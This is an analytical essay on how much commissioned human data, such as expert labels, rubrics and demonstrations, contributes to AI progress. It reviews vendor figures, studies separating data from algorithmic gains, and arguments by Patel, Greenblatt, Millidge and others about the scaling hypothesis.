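Vendors' headcounts are a poor measure of labour. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates but doesn't say how many are working at any one time. Angelo reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, while Dzieza reports that 30,000 work on its platform each week. The investment research site Sacra reports more than 30,000 active each week, over 100,000 hired to date and a pool of over 300,000.

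Mercor's own figures give a rough estimate of how much its contractors work. In January 2026 it was paying them about $2 million a day, or $14 million a week. At $86 an hour, that would buy about 163,000 hours of work a week, or only 5.4 hours for each of 30,000 people. The total is equivalent to about 4,000 full-time workers.

An average of 5.4 hours a week is surprisingly low if contractors typically work 10 to 40. Many may log in only briefly, or the $86 an hour may be an average across job types that gives too little weight to large, low-paid projects such as video tagging. If the true average were $40 an hour, the same money would buy about 350,000 hours, or nearly 12 per person. So even if the figures for Mercor's payments are correct, the hours worked are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

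### The paradox of automation's last mile

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, offers a theory of why automation keeps producing jobs like these. When a company automates a task, it hires people to handle the cases the machine can't. The machine may eventually learn to handle those cases, and that temporary labour market disappears, but by then the company is trying to automate something harder and needs people for that. Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile.

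One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software can't match his new selfie to the photo on file, so a worker in India compares the two pictures and decides whether the driver can start work.

Stumpers fit the theory almost perfectly, because their job is to find what the model still can't do. xAI's dismissal of generalists and recruitment of specialists also fits, if the company dropped the generalists' work because Grok no longer needed it. The Kenyan case supports only half of the theory, because a new technology created the job but the job ended for reasons unrelated to automation. Mechanical Turk may have closed because automation destroyed its labour market, but Amazon's notice is not enough to establish this.

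The theory would also explain how models can need less human labour for each capability while relying more on experts, since developers move on to harder tasks once a model has mastered easier ones. The cases are consistent with this, but they don't show how much labour a given skill takes.

The theory also doesn't predict how much work there will be. It would hold whether a hundred lawyers replaced a million crowd workers or a million lawyers replaced a hundred. In the Uber example, someone has to check a photo each time the software fails, whereas most human data, such as a rubric, can train a model to handle similar cases without help. Training work could therefore run out if models learned to teach themselves new skills, or if developers ran out of skills worth teaching. Gray and Suri's claim that new tasks will keep appearing is an extrapolation from history, though none of the cases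 here contradicts it.

### When annotators use models

Some of the work that developers buy as human data comes partly from language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used them (cited in Сизов). They based this on only a few dozen workers doing a single task, summarising medical abstracts. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the share for all tasks was probably lower at the time.

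Vendors forbid the practice because they sell verified human expertise, and Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their activity. Vendors' employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work. A retail expert who had to write prompts that stump chatbots told him that her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She got around the rules by turning off the tracking software, asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to word her prompt so that they couldn't answer it, and having another chatbot make the result sound more human.

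When an expert annotator uses a chatbot to produce labels, the developer pays for an expert and records the labels as human, so a count of human-made items overstates the human contribution. If the developer had generated the labels with a model itself, it would have paid only the model's price and could have counted them as synthetic. The developer may also be paying for information its model in training already contains, if the annotator's chatbot is no more knowledgeable than that model.

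Paid hours can also understate human labour. Another Mercor contractor turned off the tracking software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he went over the target time, because he was afraid of losing the job. The retail expert's official time per task fell by 56%, but the drop came from a tighter deadline, unrecorded work and a chatbot's help, so it is not evidence that the model in training needed less teaching.

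## Studies of how much progress human data explains

Spending and hours measure how much human data developers buy, but not how much it improves their models. A developer could spend $1 billion on rubrics and gain less than it would from a better filter for web pages. To measure what human data contributes, researchers have to separate its effect from those of more compute, better algorithms and better selection of existing text. They have made some progress on this for existing text, but still have only informed guesses for commissioned human labour.

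### What counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers often credit algorithms with whatever progress additional compute can't explain. They choose a level of performance and compare the training compute that models from different years needed to reach it. Suppose a 2024 model scores 70% on a test after training with 10²⁴ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps), and a 2025 model reaches the same score with 10²³. By this measure, algorithms have become ten times more efficient. A single innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2.

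The tenfold improvement would look the same whether the developer had invented a better training method, filtered spam out of the training text, or paid experts for 50,000 worked solutions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* therefore includes data quality in its definition of algorithmic progress. As a result, when a developer uses human labour in place of compute, the statistics count this as an improvement in algorithms.

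Distillation has a similar effect, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model, with about 3% of the training compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 230 models. Their much-cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold each year, or roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

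Anson Ho has since questioned this kind of estimate, including his own, in a review for Epoch AI. The estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Parker Whitfill argued that Ho's method could overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

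If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. His two explanations are that developers have better data and that some older innovations become more valuable as compute grows.

### Innovations that pay off at scale

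Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models at MIT's FutureTech research group and ran ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time to measure how much it contributes. Most components gave less than a twofold gain.

They also compared modern Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. In one small-scale test, the Transformer and all the other tested improvements together made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a gain of 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

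The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for other innovations:

| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
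| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. On this measure, two innovations account for 88% of the total, and much of their effect appeared only as developers spent more on compute. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, or about a fifth of all progress, but they assumed that its gain was the same at every scale.

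This is good evidence that an innovation's value can depend on scale, but the size of the effect in 2023 is much less certain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the researchers had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude.

If the true total is 22,000, the 3,360-fold gain leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues mention data selection only as one possible explanation, along with better tokenizers and many small innovations. They ran no experiments on datasets, but they cite an earlier comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. The unexplained factor was smaller, at 3.2, in an earlier version of the paper, which explained a 6,930-fold gain.

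Knowing the remainder precisely would still reveal little about human data, because the 22,000-fold estimate measures how well models predict text, and learning a new professional skill hardly changes a model's average loss. A developer could spend heavily on legal rubrics and produce a much better legal assistant, yet show almost no progress by this measure. Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, said in an online discussion that the team does not claim that data fills the gap, or that its results explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

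### Millidge's case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data, and Ho considers this the best argument for the first explanation. Millidge says that only a few changes to algorithms have had a large effect since about 2022. Meanwhile, developers have moved from training on nearly unfiltered web pages to training on text meant to teach the skills they want, much of it written by models, and have paid experts to write questions, answers and reasoning.

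Millidge's main example compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's more recent Qwen3. He says their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset that was much closer to what benchmarks test. He also thinks a model as large as GPT-4 would have been substantially worse if it had been trained on GPT-3's dataset, even if that dataset had been enlarged to the size of GPT-4's.

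These comparisons are persuasive evidence that data matters in general, but Millidge relies on his experience and gives no measurements. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Qwen3's advantage came from a larger dataset, better text or commissioned work. Forethought also finds it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the measured gains. It adds that such improvements may become harder once data matches the work of the best human experts, because developers can no longer collect better examples from people.

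The person who linked to Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong cited the MIT study as support for it, but later withdrew that interpretation of the study. Millidge did not retract his argument.

Data and algorithms often work only in combination, which makes their contributions hard to separate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) puts expert data, synthetic data and filtering in one category and better learning algorithms in another. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't fit this division. A collection of hard mathematics problems with answer keys has little training value until someone invents a method that can learn from them, and the method needs the problems, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

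Byrnes also tried to break down one known improvement. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). The better data was educational text selected from the web. He chose the factors to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but do not confirm it.

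### The Patel–Han experiment

Millidge proposed a more direct test: training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same amount of compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran an experiment of this kind and published the results in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

The study used one publicly documented training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The original plan also included data from 2026. The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

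Patel and Han trained models on all 49 combinations at one compute budget, and on some of them at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because some datasets are less predictable than others, which makes comparing losses unfair. At the largest budget, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

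In Patel and Han's results, data contributed about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and recipes about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two thirds of the total. They describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large as the recipe gain, but counting doublings is more informative because efficiency gains multiply.

Even this split is approximate. If the two gains were fully independent, they would combine to about 44-fold. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. They still consider the gains mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Some of the discrepancy may be noise, since they trained most combinations only once.

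The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mainly measure knowledge found in ordinary English web pages. A coding test might have reversed the order. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Emmy Liu and colleagues (2025) compared existing models and found a similar trade-off. The proportion of code in the training data affected language and coding tasks differently, and 15% to 25% code was the best compromise. Adding information about such choices to model size and amount of text improved their predictions of performance by 3% to 28%.

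The balance could also change with scale. The largest budget tested was about 1/1,300 of the one Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because bad text uses up their limited capacity. They also think the main value of better recipes may be in making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

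For the question of human labour, the most important limit is that most of the datasets they tested are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. None of the measured gain comes from demonstrations, rubrics or other commissioned work. Ryan Greenblatt had distinguished between filtering data and commissioning it when he discussed the plan with Patel. He considered the move from OpenWebText to better-filtered collections an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can find better filters by running experiments, without hiring experts to write anything.

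The experiment therefore supports Millidge's view of pretraining data, but not the idea that paid experts drive pretraining progress. Patel and Han add that many gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning, which they did not study and in which developers use much of the data they commission.

### Greenblatt's 25%

In August 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on having experts create or label individual examples had stayed at about $100 million a year. At that pace, a year's progress would take less than 16 months. For comparison, $100 million is a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on experts and RL environments in 2025.

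This is a judgement, and he did not derive the figure from an experiment or a model. He gives five reasons for it:

- Developers spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments, and spending on expert data isn't growing especially fast.
- Research into better ways of making data, such as better filters, matters more than paying people to produce more of it.
- AI is unusually good at speeding up data production, so RL environments have improved mainly because of better models and better research.
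- Most labelling calls for decent general judgement, and the labeller doesn't need to know more than the model.
- Skills transfer. Anthropic doesn't seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

The third reason fits the developers' reports of tens of thousands of practice tasks that models built. The first reason's claim about growth is doubtful given how fast Mercor's billings rose in 2026, although one vendor can grow much faster than the market. The fifth relies on mathematics and security, where programs can check many results. It would be stronger if models had improved as much in fields such as law without much expert data, but outsiders don't know how much of that data each developer bought.

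Patel thinks human experts matter far more. He argued in the interview that making GPT-3.5 much better at coding would have been very difficult without them. He gave oil, which makes up about 1.5% of GDP, as an example of a small but essential input.

Both could be right, because they consider removing different amounts of data. Patel imagines removing all of it, while Greenblatt would keep the first $100 million. Suppose the first $100 million teaches a model how to approach most kinds of professional work, and the next $900 million covers rarer cases. Cutting the budget by 90% might then slow progress only slightly, even though cutting it to zero would be disastrous. Greenblatt's estimate covers only the effect of spending beyond the first $100 million, so it doesn't imply that expert data as a whole explains less than a quarter of progress.

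### What the short lag of open models shows

Patel also argues for the importance of data from how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he notes that a follower can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy hidden details such as the training settings or small changes to the architecture. He argues that followers would take longer to catch up if those details drove most progress, and concludes that data must be the main driver.

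Successful distillation shows that good examples help the follower, but it doesn't show that the leading model became good by learning from examples people wrote. A model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including compute, algorithms and practice on problems that programs can check. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for example, came mainly from reinforcement learning, not large-scale annotation, but another company could still copy it by training on R1's answers.

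Followers may also catch up without copying data. Training methods spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs, and developers of open-weight models invent methods of their own. In reply to Byrnes, one commenter listed 15 techniques from the published reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 alone. Knowing that a leader's approach works also helps a follower avoid wasting compute on failed approaches.

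If software improves quickly for everyone, that alone could explain why followers are only a short time behind the leader. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability by slightly more than half in four months. A follower with the same methods and data but half the leader's compute would therefore be about four months behind. Ho makes a similar argument about how quickly DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1, though he thinks distillation may have helped.

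The lag may also be longer than four months. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference could come from outside companies running open models badly during private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. If followers do much worse on skills that are hard to copy from answers, that would suggest distillation explains part of their success elsewhere, but it wouldn't show how much human work the leader needed.

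### An experiment on expert data

In the interview, Greenblatt suggested testing this directly by comparing two ways of post-training a model, both with access to internet data. The first would use the best current methods, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 building the training process, and only a tiny amount of expert data. The second would use 2024 methods and a very large amount of expert data. He expects the first to do quite well, but acknowledges that choosing the starting model is awkward, because Mythos 5 may not be able to train a model better than itself.

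His comparison changes the methods and the amount of expert data at the same time, so it could show which combination works better but not how much the methods or the data contribute. Two more runs would separate the two effects, one using current methods with a large amount of expert data and the other using 2024 methods with very little. The difference between the two runs with current methods would show how much expert data adds today. Comparing that with the difference between the two runs with 2024 methods would show whether better methods have made expert data less valuable.

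To test the weak and strong versions of the scaling hypothesis, a developer would also have to vary the size of the pretrained model and the amount of expert data. It would record both the number of examples and the hours people worked, and test the models on professional tasks that the expert data covered and on tasks it didn't.

Because Mythos 5 may have learned from expert data, the experiment could show only how much new expert work a developer needs once it has such a model. To measure the total contribution of human data, the developer would need a helper model trained without any commissioned work.

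## Whether the trend counts against the scaling hypothesis

People who disagree about scaling have to argue from what developers do, because they lack an experiment that varies both model size and the amount of expert data. Developers are buying more human data even as their models get larger. Some writers think this suggests that scale is not producing general learners. Others think any developer with a successful product would buy more data.

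Many of these arguments are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dwarkesh Patel defines as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Whether scaling leads to AGI is a separate question, because general methods could keep improving with scale for decades without reaching it. The neutral version of the scaling hypothesis has no implications for labour, so purchases of human data can be evidence for or against only the strong version (enough scale removes the need for task-specific human data) and the weak version (larger models need less of it for each skill).

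### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, put the case against current methods as a dilemma:

1. Developers pay to teach models particular skills before release, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, they could pick up these skills themselves, and the teaching is pointless.
3. If models will not soon learn on the job, AGI is not near.
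4. Therefore either the teaching is pointless or AGI is not near.

Patel thinks developers' behaviour suggests that AGI is not near. His clearest example is robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But the software learns so much more slowly than a person that developers have to collect examples from a thousand different homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

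One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but objects that much of a job is specific to one employer. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do that would be easy. But her laboratory would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task, whereas a human colleague could learn both from a few corrections.

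The concession about common tools still weakens the dilemma. If it makes sense to teach those skills once even to models that can learn on the job, then buying data to teach them is no evidence that developers expect models to learn slowly. A developer that sells a model for a year may also earn back the cost of teaching it Excel in that year, even if its successor can learn Excel unaided. The purchases suggest that developers don't expect human-like learning before they recover the cost of the data, which could take a year or two.

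Another reply is that developers only need to build an AI researcher, and millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for it, however many copies of it are running. He also points out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

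The slides are weak evidence, since a developer still needs income while it works on automating research. A process can also produce an ability that it lacks, as evolution did when it produced brains that can do mathematics. But evolution had an enormous amount of time, so the example shows only that this is possible.

A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay suggested that a model that practises in enough different workspaces may become quicker at learning unfamiliar ones. Greenblatt makes a similar argument in an interview with Patel. He would train models on many tasks that require them to work out their situation and learn quickly from feedback, and he expects the skill to carry over to a real workplace, such as a chip factory. Researchers could test this by checking whether models that have practised in more environments need less help with new ones.

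Even if the dilemma is sound, it counts only against the claim that today's methods will soon produce a human-like learner. It doesn't affect the weak version, because a model that can't learn on the job may still need fewer examples than a smaller model.

In pretraining, the loss falls smoothly as compute grows over many orders of magnitude, but Patel knew of no similar public trend for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He cited Toby Ord's estimate that a boost comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord inferred this from a few benchmark charts for OpenAI's o-series models, so the number is very uncertain. But if returns to compute were anywhere near that poor, developers would have good reason to buy better tasks instead of more compute.

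### The comparison with expert systems

In the 1980s, many companies tried to automate professional judgement with expert systems. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease". The systems could work well in a narrow field, but people had to write and maintain the rules, and the rules were of little use for cases nobody had foreseen.

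Millidge sees today's spending as a large-scale return to this approach. Experts no longer write their thinking down as code. Instead, they supply many worked examples, and developers train models to imitate them. His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Developers pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and reasoning for the very capabilities they want to improve.
2. A system with the core learning ability of an AGI would not need so much carefully designed teaching.
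3. Therefore current models still lack that ability.

Millidge concluded that AGI was probably somewhat further away than he had thought. Covering every human skill in this way would be very expensive and slow, and he doubted that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

The comparison with expert systems is imperfect, because a rule in an expert system applies only to the cases its author described. Training on an example can improve a model's answers to quite different questions, as the experiments with InstructGPT and with a single mathematics problem showed. More compute also gets more out of an expert's work, since a model can attempt one problem thousands of times. But fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, as it did at Baseten, so examples don't always generalise better than rules.

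Millidge also describes a development that favours scaling. Reinforcement learning began to work well partly because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some problems without help, so training had correct answers to reward. For those problems, a better starting model reduced the need for human demonstrations. But Millidge credits much of this to better data, which may include commissioned work.

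The work of Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments, can look much like writing rules. Tom Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the company describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer, who tries to correct one failure observed in a leading model. Reed also quotes Zhengdong Wang as saying that developers used to get "bundles of capabilities" from greater scale and now have to work for each one.

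Yet Mechanize apparently expects reinforcement learning to eventually generalise more broadly, much as pretraining did in the era of GPT-2. If Mechanize is right, the engineers' weeks of work would produce more than a list of corrections. Reed is unconvinced, because developers have had well over a year to demonstrate this kind of generalisation and he has seen no compelling evidence of it. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers believe that buying enough of them will produce general skills.

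The company's founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, don't expect this to happen quickly. Their interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Both worked on the corrected Chinchilla formula and had been AI forecasters at Epoch AI, so people who have studied scaling closely can believe that reinforcement learning will generalise and still expect AGI to take decades.

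### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Patel's argument of June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill:

1. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, so a new skill first requires human examples.
2. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write answers, rubrics and explanations of their reasoning.
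3. An educated person can learn a new skill from far fewer teachers.
4. Making current models larger cannot close so wide a gap.
5. Therefore people learn in a way that greater scale will not reproduce.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, at roughly 2,000 words an hour. Frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 7 to 8.5, leaving a gap of nearly 6,000-fold at best.

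Patel considers the objection that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning method than the learned content. Counting sights and sounds would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people take in far less of this data and are just as intelligent.

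His comparison with adults is more relevant to paid labour. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, and evolution and childhood can't explain why a pretrained model would need them.

Token counts may exaggerate the gap, though. A reader pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. A person never reaches the model's loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much text each needs to learn the same thing. Another reader observed that a small fall in loss might greatly improve a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The Chinchilla formula doesn't measure this ability.

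Greenblatt gives an example of such learning. He thinks a current model can understand a large, unfamiliar code base about as well after an hour as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He puts the equivalent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet at perhaps a day of a person's work. These are impressions rather than measurements, but if he is right, models have become much better at learning some things without any new commissioned labour, since no expert writes lessons about that code base.

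The claim that each skill takes hundreds of experts is the weakest premise. Patel gives no source for the number, and job listings at Mercor and Surge show only what developers want to buy. A developer that wants to finish in a month might hire 300 lawyers when 30 would be enough given more time. Even an accurate count for 2026 would not show whether the requirement is falling. If the previous generation of models needed 1,000 experts to learn the same skill, 300 would be evidence for the weak version.

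### One hour of work, a billion sessions

Patel himself explains why developers might sensibly buy so much teaching. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be a hopeless trainee, since one person can work on only one project at a time. But a developer can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. This is called amortization, and it leads to an argument that the trend does not count against scaling:

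1. Developers can copy what a model learns from an hour of expert work into every session at almost no extra cost.
2. As more people use the model, that hour becomes more valuable to the developer.
3. Therefore demand for expert work can rise even while each skill requires fewer hours.

Suppose an hour of teaching costs $100. A lesson that a human employee will use 10,000 times has to be worth at least a cent per use to cover that cost. If a model will use it a billion times, it only has to be worth one hundred-thousandth of a cent per use. A model with ten times as many users justifies lessons that are a tenth as useful, so the developer also pays for teaching on rarer tasks and smaller mistakes.

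Will DePue adds in *A Stargate for Data* that data can become more valuable as a model gets closer to doing a whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. The last few percentage points of reliability may therefore be worth far more than the first few, even if they are more expensive to teach.

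Amortization helps little when a task is rare. If training a model for one laboratory's slides costs $50,000 and the laboratory examines 5,000 of them, the training costs $10 a slide, and a biologist may be cheaper. Amortization is therefore not a good reply to the macrophage example, but it is a good reply to the Excel example, because millions of people use Excel. How much developers can achieve by teaching skills in advance depends on how much of the economy's work uses skills as widely shared as Excel.

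Higher spending is therefore compatible with the weak version but doesn't confirm it, because demand would also rise if the hours per skill stayed constant or grew more slowly than the value of each hour.

### Whether skills transfer

Greenblatt argues that Anthropic's models keep getting better at mathematics and cybersecurity, apparently without many experts labelling data in those fields. He infers that much of the improvement transfers from training on other things.

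DePue draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the same fields. He thinks OpenAI has pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each company concentrated on collecting data in that field. He credits dedicated research teams, custom tasks and environments, and carefully chosen text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

Both writers could be right about what happened. A small research team can produce a great deal of focused data without hiring many experts to label it, by collecting existing problems, having models build thousands more and using programs to check the answers. But training on that data would weaken Greenblatt's inference, since the models would have practised mathematics and security directly. Neither writer has figures for how many experts each developer hired.

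Fields without automatic checks provide a better test. Greenblatt says it is hard to find one where models haven't improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, even if they are still worse than typical professionals at parts of the job. He also suspects that most training environments are quite different from how people use the model, so some skill must transfer. Patel doubts that it transfers far enough. He thinks a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replies that a quick learner with time to practise and consult people would do fairly well.

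DePue believes leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had the same range of data for them. This is some evidence that transfer is limited, because the missing data would matter much less if skill at coding transferred fully. But work in accounting and law is also harder to check automatically, so the range of data can't explain the whole difference.

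The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the interview, rejects Patel's framing of the problem. He takes Patel's view to be that a model learns to do something only from many checkable examples of that thing, though it may combine what it has learned in modestly new ways. Mowshowitz doesn't think even current models work like this, so he considers it a mistake to ask which skills developers will have data for. A reader of his response argued that current models can do many things for which nobody had examples of an AI doing them. If the answer is that the models learned from simpler examples, the reader asked how simple those examples can be.

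This is a good objection to a strict version of Patel's view, and the experiments described earlier support it, since they found gains well outside the training examples. But it establishes only that transfer happens. Developers also need to know how much transfer reduces the teaching needed for the next skill, and for most professional work nobody has published a measurement of this.

### Oil and the size of a budget

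Greenblatt also argues from the size of the budgets:

1. Leading developers spend far more on compute than on data.
2. Developers tend to spend most on whatever contributes most to progress.
3. Therefore human data is not the main cause of progress.

Patel replied by comparing data to oil, which is a small share of GDP but which the economy can't do without. Greenblatt answered that Patel himself had just treated price as evidence of importance, when he cited Google's reported offer for Mechanize as a sign that expert data matters. By that standard, compute and researchers' salaries must matter more, because developers spend more on them. Patel also suggested that developers spend so much on compute because it is easier to buy more compute than more data. If so, the small data budget might reflect a shortage of good data.

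The oil example shows the difference between an input's average importance, which covers everything it contributes, and its marginal importance, which is the effect of having slightly more or less of it. Economists have a rule of thumb for marginal importance. If buyers can get as much of an input as they want at its market price, a small percentage cut in the input reduces output by about that percentage times the input's share of costs. OpenAI's plans imply that human data makes up roughly 5% of its R&D budget, so by this rule a 10% cut in human data would reduce output by about 0.5%.

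For large cuts, the result depends on what can replace the input. A standard formula for output Y from compute C and human data D, both set to 1 at the start, is

Y = (0.95 × C^ρ + 0.05 × D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The table keeps compute constant and reduces human data. The numbers are illustrative, and output here could be any measure of what the developer achieves.

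| Cut in human data | Loss of output if replacement is hard (ρ = −1) | Loss of output if replacement is easy (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 13% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 31% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 83% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 9.8% |

Human data starts at 5% of the budget in both columns, and a small cut to it lowers output by nearly the same amount. Removing all of it stops output completely in one column and lowers it by less than a tenth in the other. The budget share is therefore compatible with both Patel's belief that human data is indispensable and Greenblatt's belief that the recent growth in spending hasn't mattered much. Greenblatt suggested in the interview that removing the last two doublings of expert data, a 75% cut, wouldn't make a huge difference. In the example, that cut lowers output by 13% or 4.9%, depending on the column.

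Only the bottom row matters for the strong version, which is false if output collapses without human data however large the model is, even if developers spend very little on that data. To test this, developers would have to measure how well models and automatic checks can replace people when hardly any human data is left. Replacement at the margin already seems fairly easy in mathematics and programming, but much less is known about law and medicine.

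### What happens if AI automates its own research

The answer affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better systems at an increasing pace. Forethought examined whether a lack of data would prevent this. It considers the three kinds of shortage introduced earlier (quantity, quality and coverage) at three stages: before AI matches people at AI research, during the explosion that might follow, and when AI spreads through the wider economy.

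Forethought expects the most serious delay to come before the intelligence explosion begins. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly, developers may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job, including judging which experiments to run. They might record employees' screens or build many practice environments. This would take much the same kind of human work that developers buy now, but only for AI research.

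In a software explosion, progress comes from better software while the stock of chips stays fairly constant. Forethought sees little problem with the quantity of data in this case, since better software needs less data for the same capability, but it expects two other difficulties.

New techniques invented by AI would have no human literature for models to learn from. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invented a replacement, the next model would not learn to use it as well from a few AI-written papers. Developers would have to generate a large body of examples or make training more efficient. Forethought calls this extra work a paradigm tax.

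Good data would also become harder to produce once models surpassed the best human experts, because the models would have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for much longer than usual. Forethought thinks they could do this because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

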